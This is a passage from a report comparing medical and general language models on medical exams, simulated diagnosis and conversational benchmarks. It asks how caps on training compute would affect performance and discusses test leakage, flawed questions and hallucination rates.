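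*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of 61 models on 30 medical tests, supports the same conclusion. For the 19 tests with checkable answers, including multiple-choice exams and medical calculations, it ranked the models by a weighted average of their win rates. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 0.663. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, a general model whose name indicates 3 billion active parameters, came ninth with 0.589, ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Training Qwen3 Next would take more than about 55 trillion tokens to pass 10^24 FLOP. The older Qwen3 30B-A3B, pretrained with roughly 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, scored 0.559, slightly above Baichuan-M2 and well above MedGemma 27B (0.502).

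A 10^24 cap would therefore lower exam scores less than the older medical models suggest. The best models that appear to fit under it are general models, and these comparisons don't include versions of them adapted to medicine. Whether adapting them would help is a separate question.

### Medical models against their base models

A medical model's score is weak evidence of what medical training adds unless someone tests the base model under the same conditions. Hernández Cano and colleagues made this comparison for Meditron by fine-tuning its base model, Llama 2, on the same practice questions and giving it the same test.

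| MedQA, four options (%) | Sample questions only | After fine-tuning on practice questions | Fine-tuned, best of five by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35.4 | 49.6 | – |
| Meditron-7B | 37.4 | 52.0 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.4 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| Meditron-70B | 59.8 | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 48 billion tokens of medical papers and guidelines raised its score by about two points, which is within the margin of error for the untuned models. Training on about 10,000 practice questions raised it by more than 14 points. At 70 billion parameters, the medical literature added more, up to 6.4 points with voting, and the practice questions added less. Averaged over all the tests, Meditron-70B scored 72.0% and Llama 2 scored 69.2%. On MMLU, which has no practice questions of its own, fine-tuned Llama 2 scored slightly higher than Meditron-70B.

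Before fine-tuning, Meditron-70B made its largest gain on PubMedQA, scoring 79.8% against Llama 2's 72.8%. That test uses PubMed abstracts, and the EPFL team had trained Meditron on millions of them. Fine-tuning both models on PubMedQA questions shrank the gap to two points. Still, the medical training stage raised total training compute by only about 2%, which is little even for an average gain of three points.

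MedGemma's gains look much larger. On MedQA, Gemma 3 4B scored 50.7% and MedGemma 4B scored 64.4%. At 27 billion parameters, the score rose from 74.9% to 87.7%. But medical training was not the only difference between the models. MedGemma was trained on a larger model's answers to questions, about half of which were practice questions for MedQA and MedMCQA. Google also gave MedGemma 27B extra test-time compute, and the report does not mention any for Gemma 3.

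Medical training had mixed results on exams for which Google had no practice questions to train on. MedGemma 4B did worse than its base on MMLU's college biology questions (70.8% against 77.8%), and MedGemma 27B tied with its base on clinical knowledge. On MedXpertQA, a harder exam that Google kept out of training, the 4B model gained only 2.6 points, but the 27B model gained ten. That larger gain is the best evidence that MedGemma 27B learned more than the format of the exam. Outside medicine, MedGemma 27B did worse than its base, scoring 60.2% against 67.5% on MMLU Pro, a difficult general exam.

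The gain from medical training seems to depend on how it is done. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second medical model made from Gemma 3 27B, trained on public medical questions, guidelines and synthetic cases after material that overlapped with the tests was removed. Its developers' MedQA score, as listed in NAVER's comparison, is 77.6%, less than three points above Google's figure for plain Gemma 3 and ten below MedGemma. The team had more success with Apertus-70B, a weaker general model whose training data are public, raising its average over several medical tests from 47.2% to 53.8%.

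#### OpenBioLLM and the case for doing nothing

Saama AI Labs compared OpenBioLLM with GPT-4, Gemini, Meditron and others, and reported that OpenBioLLM had the best average over nine tests. Saama left Llama 3, the model OpenBioLLM is based on, out of its table. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*. They used multiple-choice case challenges from the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), and chose recent material that the medical models were unlikely to have seen in fine-tuning.

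At 70 billion parameters, the medical model OpenBioLLM and Llama 3 scored about the same. OpenBioLLM scored 66.4% on the JAMA cases and Llama 3 scored 65.0%, a difference of two questions out of 140. On the 347 NEJM cases, OpenBioLLM scored 74.1% and Llama 3 scored 74.6%. At 8 billion parameters, OpenBioLLM did far worse than Llama 3, scoring 30.0% against 64.3% on the NEJM cases and 17.9% against 57.1% on the JAMA cases.

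Losses that large probably reflect how the small models answered as well as what they knew. Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on the NEJM cases, far below what guessing would give, and Dorfner and colleagues had to rearrange their prompts before it produced anything comprehensible. Saama AI Labs warns that OpenBioLLM performs worse unless the user follows Llama 3's exact prompt format. A hospital would still be right to count this against a model, since one that knows the answer but can't follow instructions isn't much use. Med42-70B, a medical version of Llama 2, was an exception to these losses and beat the plain chat version by 13 points on the NEJM cases.

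*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) made the sceptical case more systematically by comparing seven medical language models with their base models, with prompts optimised separately for each model. Only BioMistral-7B consistently beat its base. Dorfner and colleagues had found it well behind the version of Mistral they tested, so even this result depends on the prompts and the comparison model. The paper gives a plausible reason why the other medical models did not consistently improve on their bases, which is that developers had probably already trained the general models on much of the public medical text.

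#### Do newer medical models do better?

Medical training improves results on medical exam questions somewhat. Warner and colleagues compared newer medical models with their bases, leaving out models from 2023 and 2024 as outdated. MedGemma had a higher win rate than Gemma 3 at both sizes, with 0.378 against 0.321 at 4 billion parameters and 0.502 against 0.461 at 27 billion. Baichuan-M2 also beat its base, but it reasons before answering and the base does not, so the gain may not come from medical training. Baichuan-M3 was marginally below Qwen3-235B on these tests, at 0.598 against 0.603.

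The paper gives conflicting scores for AntAngelMed. The text reports a rise from 0.517 for its base model, Ling-flash-2.0, to 0.552, but a table gives 0.487 and 0.489. Medical training would have produced a useful gain if the text is right, but almost none if the table is. The discrepancy matters more than it would for most models because AntAngelMed is the strongest candidate for a recent medical model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP.

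Small models seem to benefit most from medical training. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports that MedGemma 4B beat Gemma 3 4B in most of eight specialties, by as much as 0.24 in diagnostic accuracy for kidney medicine. At 27 billion parameters, the medical version had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology. *MedProb* (2026) tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict the right answer from the activity of each layer in the same pairs of models. The classifier was clearly more accurate with MedGemma 4B than with Gemma 3 4B in the later layers, but its accuracy was similar for the two larger models in all layers.

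Medical training may mostly add knowledge that models can recall. In *MedMeta* (2026), models had to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Language models acting as judges rated MedGemma's conclusions above Gemma's when both worked from memory. When both received source material, neither those judges nor human experts found a significant difference. The *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) results fit this explanation. Medical and general models did about equally well at answering questions about a scientific article when given its full text, and only one pair differed significantly.

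If so, a hospital could get part of the benefit of medical training by connecting a general model to a good medical library. Medical training should also add less as general models learn more medicine, as happened with KMed-31B. When the models reasoned before answering, KMed scored 94.38% on MedQA and its base model scored 94.41%. Without reasoning, medical training added 1.3 points. The base model had little left to gain on the exam, and NAVER aimed much of the training at conversations with patients and doctors, so the flat score doesn't mean the training failed.

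Changing the base model raised scores more than medical training did. Gemma 3 27B scored 74.9% in Google's tests, and Gemma 4 31B scored 93.1% in NAVER's, even without reasoning first. Although the testers differed, this suggests that one generation of general progress was worth about 18 points, compared with 13 for MedGemma's medical training, practice questions and extra test-time compute combined. When plain Gemma 4 reasoned first, it also beat Baichuan-M3. A cap would affect exam performance much more by limiting the supply of base models than by limiting medical training.

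### Training data can outweigh size

Most medical exams test Western medicine in English, which every large developer covers. Developers differ widely in how much Chinese text they use, so exams in traditional Chinese medicine show the effect of training data more clearly. For *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 38,279 five-option questions from Chinese licensing exams in the subject and tested 29 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. The questions measure knowledge of the tradition, not whether its treatments work.

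Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B scored 60.8%, while Google's Gemma 3 12B, which has eight times as many parameters, scored 39.6%. Qwen2-1.5B almost certainly took much less compute to train. Judging by the amount of training text for the other Gemma 3 models, training the 12-billion-parameter version took between about 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Qwen2-1.5B would have needed more than 30 trillion tokens to reach even the lower figure, which is very unlikely for such a small model from 2024.

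Larger models still scored higher within each family. Qwen2.5 rose from 29.8% at half a billion parameters to 78.0% at 14 billion, the highest score of any model. OLMo 2, an American family, gained only five points between 1 and 13 billion parameters and never passed 27%. Training with more compute adds little knowledge of a subject that the training text barely covers.

The effect of a newer generation was less consistent. Qwen3.5-4B matched Qwen1.5-14B with a third of the parameters, and the largest Gemma 4 model tested, with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemma 3 12B by five points. But Qwen2.5 scored below Qwen2 at all three sizes they shared. Forecasters assume steady annual gains in efficiency, but those gains are averages over many tasks, and a new release may not improve scores in a particular medical subject.

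Huang and colleagues think the amount of Chinese text in training is the most plausible explanation for the gap between model families. Outsiders can't check this for Qwen or Gemma, because Alibaba and Google don't publish the training data. Another possible explanation is that Alibaba trained its models on some of the test questions, since part of the question set comes from a web archive of past exam papers.

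The comparison with human practitioners gives some reason to suspect that the questions leaked into training data. A group of 101 licensed practitioners answered a subset of the questions, with three people on each. Their majority answer was right 64.9% of the time, and nine models did better, all from the Qwen family. Qwen2-7B averaged 86.7% on this subset and 87.3% on the 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a leaked answer is as easy to recall for a hard question as for an easy one. But low-scoring models also showed no drop on the harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove a leak, and different questions may be hard for people and for models.

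### Why these exams now separate models poorly

Vals AI stopped running MedQA on new models in April 2026 because almost all recent ones scored above 95%. The order at the top of its final leaderboard is little help to a buyer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, ranks first, ahead of GPT-5.4, and the small GPT-5 Mini ranks above the later GPT-5.2. MedQA has 1,273 questions, so a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points from the choice of questions alone. The gap between KMed-31B and GPT-5.6 Sol is about 26 questions.

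PubMedQA reached its ceiling earlier and at a lower level. Fine-tuned Meditron-70B scored 81.6% on it in 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.2% in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came between them, scored 75.8%. PubMedQA scores therefore don't reflect how much frontier models improved at medicine in those years.

#### Faulty questions

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the exams. NAVER's team found MedQA questions that refer to an image or heart tracing missing from the text, and others that make no sense without their answer options. The team removed such questions from its training data, but researchers still use the standard test with any flaws it has. If 3% of the test's answer key were wrong, a perfect doctor would score about 97%, barely above today's frontier models.

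MMLU's virology questions look worse. In Google's 2025 comparison, o3 scored 100% on medical genetics but 56% on virology, and no model passed 60% on virology. Gemma 3 27B, which is far weaker elsewhere, still reached 51%. Virology is unlikely to be uniquely hard for every model, so the most likely explanation is a faulty answer key. An expert would have to check the questions one by one to confirm this.

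#### Leaked questions and practice

MedQA has been public since 2020, so its test questions may well be in the text that developers collect from the web. Google acknowledges in its MedGemma report that rising scores on old tests could partly reflect such leaks. Medical developers can remove test questions from their own training data, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did, but they can't remove what the base model has already learned. Vals AI's leaderboard uses a sample of 2,000 MedQA questions, but the official test set has only 1,273, so at least 727 must come from the portions that developers use for training and tuning.

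Training on the official practice questions is allowed, and medical students do the same, but the resulting score predicts performance on other exams less well. NAVER tested several models on translated questions from Israel's 2022 specialist board exams, which are harder and less familiar.

| Model | MedQA (%) | Israeli specialist exams (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.7 | 57.7 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
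| Baichuan-M3 | 93.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (general) | 94.4 | 79.5 |
| KMed-31B | 94.4 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (general) | 96.3 | 85.1 |

MedGemma 27B trails Claude Opus 5 by less than nine points on MedQA and by 27 on the Israeli exams. These gaps aren't fully comparable, because MedGemma answered the Israeli questions without a reasoning mode, whereas its MedQA score was reported by Google and benefited from extra test-time compute. Baichuan-M3 reasoned before answering on both tests, and its gap grew from three points on MedQA to ten on the Israeli exams. KMed-31B's gap grew from two points to five. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would therefore still lower exam scores somewhat, though the best models likely to fit under it have closed most of the gap.

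#### Small changes in the question

Exam scores also depend on whether a model gives its answers in the required format. Vals AI lists Command R+, a general model from Cohere, at 2.7% because it often failed to do so. Warner and colleagues found that small models and medically trained ones were especially likely to fail to follow formatting instructions, and wrote a marking program that accepts either the letter or the text of the right answer.

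The researchers then shuffled the answer options. This affected even frontier models. On one small test, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between different orders and by only two when the order stayed the same. Smaller models were generally affected more, and their scores also fell more when the researchers added a fifth, wrong option to questions that had four. A smaller model that matches a larger one on a standard exam may therefore be less reliable when the answer options change.

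## How large is the gap on difficult diagnosis and rare medical facts?

The best models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP score within about three points of frontier models on MedQA, but they fall much further behind on harder tests. On one exam written for specialists, the gap is close to 50 points. When models diagnose simulated patients step by step, the gap is between about 4 and 13 points, with the larger figure for rare diseases. Part of the difference seems to come from facts that the smaller models never stored, some of which a search tool could supply.

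### A specialist exam with ten options

*MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,460 expert-level questions covering 17 specialties. A little over half use text alone, and the rest include images. The team rewrote questions to reduce the chance that models had already seen them, and experts checked the rewritten versions over several rounds. Each text question has about ten options, so guessing scores roughly 10%.

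In Google's 2026 tests, MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 16.4% on the text questions, MedGemma 27B 21.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 78.2%, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. Lucky guesses make up much of the two lower scores. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 10.

On that assumption, MedGemma 1.5 4B had learned 7% of the answers, MedGemma 27B 13% and Gemini 3 Pro 76%. On MedQA, MedGemma 27B trailed Gemini 3 Pro by only ten points.

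MedGemma may be a weak example of what developers can build under a compute cap. *Sage-Med* (2026), a paper on medical models that handle both text and images, gives scores for several stronger models. The table combines them with Google's results from 2025 and 2026. It assumes that DeepSeek-V3.2 took about as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size, and that the two Qwen3 VL models were trained on as much text as other Qwen3 models.

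| Model | Estimated training FLOP | MedXpertQA, text questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | slightly over 1.0 × 10^23 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B (general) | 8.5 × 10^23 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (general) | undisclosed, almost certainly below 10^25 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 VL 30B-A3B (general) | 6.4 × 10^23 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (general) | 4 × 10^24 | 24.3 |
| AntAngelMed | 7.3 × 10^23 | 25.4 |
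| Baichuan-M3 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | undisclosed | 43.1 |
| o3 (general) | undisclosed | 54.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | undisclosed | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | undisclosed | 78.2 |

Replacing MedGemma 27B with Baichuan-M3 reduces the gap to Gemini 3 Pro from 56 points to 48, so the choice of model explains only a small part of it. Differences between testers may explain a few more points. Qwen3 VL 4B scored 17.5% in Google's tests but 13.7% in *Sage-Med*'s, though the two may have used different versions of the model. Warner and colleagues put the average for large open models at about 29%. Baichuan-M3 ranks near the top of that group on medical tests overall, so it might score somewhat above 30% under their conditions. Gemma 4 31B, which probably also fits under 10^25 FLOP, could score even higher, since it beat Baichuan-M3 on the Israeli specialist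 exams.

Release dates also affect the comparison. Google's leading model went from 43.1% to 78.2% in a single generation, and since Google doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from compute or better methods. Leaked questions may also have contributed, since the test has been public since January 2025 and Google states only that it kept the questions out of MedGemma's training. A leak is less likely for o3, which OpenAI released three months after the questions appeared. It still scored 24 points higher than Baichuan-M3, which was released the following year.

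The choice between the two caps makes little difference on this exam. AntAngelMed, which probably fits under 10^24 FLOP, scores five points below Baichuan-M3.

### Which tasks depend most on size?

The Medmarks comparison by Warner and colleagues covers many kinds of task and groups models by total parameters. Tiny models have fewer than 7 billion, small ones 7 to 19 billion, medium ones 20 to 40 billion, and large ones more than 40 billion, though large models can still run on one machine with eight H100 chips. A fifth class is mostly proprietary models that run on their developers' servers.

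A model's win rate on a test is the share of other models it outscores, with ties counting as half. Its overall win rate is an average across tests, with somewhat more weight on tests with more questions. On the 19 tests with checkable answers, win rates averaged 0.373 for tiny models, 0.455 for small, 0.502 for medium, 0.546 for large and 0.645 for proprietary ones.

These classes are only a rough guide to training compute because they are based on total parameter count, even for mixture-of-experts models. AntAngelMed is in the large class but probably took less compute to train than Qwen3 4B, which is in the tiny class.

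Size made the most difference on the easy part of MedConceptsQA, a test about the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. Large models averaged 94.5% and tiny ones 41.4%. Reasoning helps little with such questions, because answering them depends on having memorized what each code stands for. On LongHealth, a test of questions about long patient files, large models averaged 87% and tiny ones between 57% and 70%.

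The gap was smallest on MedXpertQA, at 14 points. The questions seem to have been too hard for the open models that run on one machine, which limited how far the larger ones could outscore the smaller ones. Warner and colleagues suggest that the questions are beyond current models of every size, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.2% in Google's tests.

Some developers' models perform much better than others of similar size. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 4B beat the average small model, Qwen3 14B beat the average medium model and Qwen3 30B-A3B beat the average large model. Qwen3 4B also matched Hermes 4 70B, a general-purpose model made from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Qwen3 4B used about a seventh as much training compute.

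The ranking changes on Medmarks' 11 open-ended tests, which mix diagnosis with conversation and note-writing. Among 12 models, GPT-5.2 came first with a win rate of 0.639, followed by GPT-5.1. Baichuan-M3 (0.568) and gpt-oss-120b (0.551) came next, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (0.471), which had led on the checkable tests. Language models graded the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini took part in nearly all the grading. This may have favoured OpenAI's models, but it wouldn't explain Baichuan-M3's lead over Gemini.

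### Diagnosing a patient step by step

In AgentClinic, a simulated clinic, the model plays a doctor and has to ask for the findings that an exam question would supply all at once. It questions a patient, orders examinations, reads the results and then names a disease. In the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google ran 415 of these cases, 215 from MedQA questions and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. GPT-4o played the patient and reported the examination results.

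On the MedQA cases, MedGemma 27B made the right diagnosis 56.2% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.3% and o3 65.8%. On the hospital cases, the figures were 46.0%, 43.8%, 48.4% and 50.6%. MedGemma trailed o3 by about ten points on the MedQA cases and five on the hospital cases, compared with 29 points on MedXpertQA in the same report. The gap on the hospital cases is nine patients out of 200, so it could be chance. Human physicians scored 54.0% on the MedQA cases in an earlier study, but GPT-4 played the patient in that study, so their score is only roughly comparable.

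MedGemma's medical training seems to have helped. Its base model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 50.7% on the MedQA cases and 35.2% on the hospital cases. MedGemma's gain of nearly 11 points on the hospital cases is the better evidence, because Google had trained it on MedQA practice questions but not on the hospital cases.

The 4-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma 3 had trouble following the instructions for the simulation, and Google gives no scores for them. These models are the clearest examples of models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, and they answer single questions fairly well. A clinic couldn't use them for a task like this without more training.

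#### Training a small model to investigate

In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a small model the diagnostic procedure. They first examined MedGemma's work on 222 cases and found errors in 155. It ordered tests with no clear connection to its candidate diagnoses, kept a diagnosis despite contrary results or switched between unrelated ones, and lost track of which tests it had already ordered.

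The team then turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. The model initially receives only the complaint, the history and the physical examination. On each of up to eight turns, it ranks the possible diagnoses, states the main uncertainty and orders tests. The simulation returns a test's result if the case report contains it and otherwise marks the test as unavailable.

Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 mini and Baichuan-M3, worked through the cases repeatedly to produce training examples. Hsu and colleagues selected the useful parts with knowledge graphs, networks that link diseases to related diseases and tests. They cut off each attempt after the last turn at which the leading diagnosis was at least as close to the correct one as the first guess. They also removed turns in which the model ordered tests too distantly related to the diagnoses it added or dropped next.

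The team used the remaining 32,681 examples to fine-tune a medical version of Qwen3-8B. They tested it on MedR-Bench (another set of simulated patients based on case reports) and on 300 rare-disease cases of their own.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Right diagnosis, MedR-Bench (%) | Right diagnosis, rare diseases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 51 | 46 |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 61 | 56 |
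| MedGemma 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 65 | 63 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 69 | 66 |
| o3-mini (general) | undisclosed | 71 | 67 |
| Medical Qwen3-8B after MedAction training | 1.7 × 10^24 | 74 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | undisclosed | 81 | 82 |

The extra training raised accuracy by 23 points on both sets and took very little compute. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, three passes through the data would need about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what MIRI's draft allows for post-training. The base model is the obstacle under a strict cap, because Qwen3-8B uses all its parameters for every token, which puts its training compute above 10^24 FLOP despite its small size.

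Some of the gain probably reflects practice with this format, since the fine-tuned model outscored Baichuan-M3, one of its teachers, which had not trained on these simulations. But a clinician who reviewed 100 of the rare cases without knowing which model had handled them also found a large improvement. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 44% to 66%, the share of appropriate tests rose from 40% to 67%, and the share of redundant tests fell from 49% to 18%. On the same cases, o3-mini made the correct diagnosis 59% of the time.

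When Hsu and colleagues trained the model on tidy sequences of tests reconstructed from case reports alone, it learned the format but diagnosed no better, and it got stuck whenever a test was unavailable. The attempts by stronger models included such setbacks and showed how to recover from them.

The fine-tuned model still trails GPT-5.4, probably because it is worse at interpreting test results, not at choosing tests. Its choices matched the tests documented in the MedR-Bench case reports slightly better than GPT-5.4's did, with a combined score for precision and completeness of 0.56 against 0.51. However, case reports list only some of the tests that a good doctor might order, so this score is an imperfect measure of test selection.

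#### Reinforcement learning helps larger models more

Hsu and colleagues later added reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct diagnoses and, to a lesser extent, useful tests. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they used a different interface, which allows one test per turn. With both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the medical Qwen3-8B went from 51% to 66% on MedR-Bench, and the general model Qwen3.5-27B went from 46% to 77%.

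Within the Qwen3.5 family, reinforcement learning added 6 points to the fine-tuned model at 4 billion parameters, 16 at 9 billion and 22 at 27 billion. MedGemma 27B gained only 6 points, perhaps because its medical training had already provided part of the same benefit. Even after both kinds of training, MedGemma 4B and Qwen3.5-4B diagnosed fewer than half the patients correctly. These results are discouraging for a 10^24 cap, but the study didn't include AntAngelMed or any other mixture-of-experts model that probably fits under it.

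MIRI's draft would allow the compute used for this training. The experiments took a little over 15,000 H200-hours in total. H200s calculate about as fast as H100s, so all the experiments together used at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the draft's post-training limit for a single model.

### Rare diseases and published case puzzles

GPT-5.4 did about as well on the rare-disease cases as on MedR-Bench, while every other model in the main comparison did worse. Its lead over the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B grew from 7 points to 13, and its lead over Baichuan-M3 grew from 12 to 16. With 300 cases, chance could account for some of that growth. The rare cases also took more turns to solve, an average of 6.8 compared with 4.5 for MedR-Bench, so the two sets differ in more than rarity. If the pattern holds, a cap on training compute would harm diagnosis more for patients like these than for ordinary ones.

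Among models under 10^25 FLOP, neither size nor medical training guarantees good results on rare diseases. *Sage-Med* reports results from RareBench, which measures how often a model's first-choice diagnosis is right across four collections of rare-disease cases. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, scored 48%, 35%, 54% and 18%. Baichuan-M3 scored 47%, 29%, 40% and 18%, and AntAngelMed scored 35%, 28%, 37% and 20%. The last collection appears to contain only 40 cases, so one case changes the score by 2.5 points.

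Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a test of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator on difficult cases that medical journals publish as puzzles for readers. The system coordinates several AI agents, and with o3 as the underlying model it diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Physicians scored 20%, but they had to work without their usual tools, so the comparison exaggerates the system's advantage.

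Much of the 85.5% accuracy may come from the multi-agent orchestration. Stanford HAI reports that multi-agent systems have improved diagnostic accuracy by 7% to more than 60% over single agents. These gains come from more test-time compute, so developers under a cap on training compute could build similar systems around smaller models. Llama 3 70B, which was trained on less than 10^25 FLOP, already did fairly well on journal cases in 2024, though it chose from a list of possible answers.

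### Remembering facts and admitting ignorance

A hard case can test both reasoning and memory. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to measure memory alone with 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident.

The test produces three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than answering partially or declining to answer. The overall index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it is negative when a model gives more wrong answers than right ones.

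In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the best index score, 4.8, because it guessed less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Claude Haiku 4.5 (16%) but guessed more. Jackson and colleagues considered gpt-oss-120b unsuitable for uses that depend on factual accuracy, even though it scored well on general tests of intelligence. It also does well on MedQA, so a model with limited factual knowledge can still get a high exam score.

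Frontier models have since improved greatly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best index, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

All these scores combine the six fields, and the ranking of models varies by field, so the gap in health alone could be larger or smaller. Knowledge of health facts accounts for 25% of Artificial Analysis's *Healthcare & Medical Index*, and avoiding wrong answers about health accounts for another 10%. The company based these weights on how often healthcare tasks call for each ability.

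A model's ability to decline questions it can't answer seems to depend less on compute than its ability to answer correctly. In 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of only 26% despite its low accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B was also less accurate than the leading models but guessed relatively rarely. In the latest results, Cohere's Command A+ has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 14%. Developers working under a compute cap could probably train a medical model to decline to answer when it is unsure, even if they couldn't make it as accurate as a frontier model.

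#### Why facts may need more parameters than reasoning does

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, which have limited capacity. It can apply one method of reasoning, such as ruling out a disease when a test contradicts it, to thousands of cases. But the gene behind a rare syndrome or the dose of a seldom-used drug is a separate fact that the model can't derive from anything else, and each such fact takes up some of that capacity. Longer reasoning can help a model apply what it knows, but it can't recover a fact the model never stored.

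OpenAI's two gpt-oss models offer a rough test of this explanation. They use a similar number of parameters per token, about 4 and 5 billion, but the larger has six times as many in total. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares them on 3,076 medical questions from four tests. The larger model led by 5 points on MedQA and by 12 on MedBullets, which has questions in the style of the later stages of the US licensing exam. It led by only 3 points on PubMedQA, where the model is given the text that contains the answer.

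Extra reasoning didn't make up the difference. Warner and colleagues ran both models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The smaller one improved from 0.482 to 0.536 at the highest setting, still below the larger one's 0.552 at the lowest. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size on memory, because OpenAI may have trained the two models differently and most of the questions also require some reasoning. The large gap on hospital codes in MedConceptsQA is more direct evidence of that effect.

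If a model's capacity for knowledge depends on its total parameters, a compute cap may restrict knowledge less than it first appears, because developers can add sub-networks to a mixture-of-experts model such as AntAngelMed with little extra training compute. PauseAI's proposal would eventually block this approach, since it also restricts models with more than 10^12 parameters.

To learn rare facts, a model needs both enough capacity and training text that contains those facts, probably more than once. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, over six times as many as AntAngelMed, but scored a point lower on MedXpertQA.

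### Could a medical library replace stored facts?

Hospitals can connect a model to a search system that finds relevant papers or guidelines and adds them to the question. This technique, called retrieval, would help most if smaller models lack facts but can correctly interpret text that contains them. Tests that supply the relevant text give some idea of whether they can.

In Google's 2026 tests, MedGemma 27B trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 5 points on PubMedQA, compared with 56 on MedXpertQA. MedGemma 1.5 4B trailed by 15 points on PubMedQA. These figures probably overstate how much retrieval narrows the gap, because PubMedQA questions are easier and frontier models have reached a ceiling on them. In Medmarks' LongHealth results, the smallest models trailed large ones by 17 to 30 points even when given the patient's file.

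A search system also has to find the right text. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs some knowledge to search well, such as what an acronym in the question means. When a doctor asks for the dose of a named drug, the question already contains the search term. In a difficult diagnosis, the disease has yet to be named, and a model that doesn't identify it as a possibility may not search for it. Searching by symptoms could help, but many diseases share symptoms.

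Models that guess too readily may not search at all, unless the software runs a search for every question. Medical training can make this worse. Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a programming tool for a test of medical calculations. Some models improved considerably, but Baichuan-M3 appeared to have lost its base model's ability to use tools. It did worse on 77 questions when the tools were available, and it never used them on 96% of those questions. A developer could probably correct this with further training, but would need to do so before relying on a medical library to fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

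## How well do they answer patients and clinicians in conversation?

Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP come closest to frontier models when they answer health questions in free text. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of this skill, Baichuan-M3 scored slightly above GPT-5.2. A general model pretrained with less than 10^24 FLOP came within a point of o3 after further training on medical rubrics. These scores probably understate the gap between the models, because HealthBench rewards thorough replies, and a small model can learn to write those without learning much more medicine.

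### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Some involve patients and others clinicians. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model writes only the next reply, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can manage a whole consultation.

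A group of 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which hold about 48,000 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Negative criteria describe faults, such as dangerous advice. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the reply and decides which criteria apply to it. The score for one conversation is

score = points earned / highest possible number of points.

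Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a two-month-old baby with a fever. At that age a fever needs urgent medical attention, so a good reply has to do more than answer the question. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does it apply to the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby seen urgently | 10 | yes |
| Asks for the temperature and how the parent measured it | 5 | no |
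| Lists warning signs, such as poor feeding | 5 | yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | yes |
| Gives a dose without knowing the baby's weight | −8 | yes |

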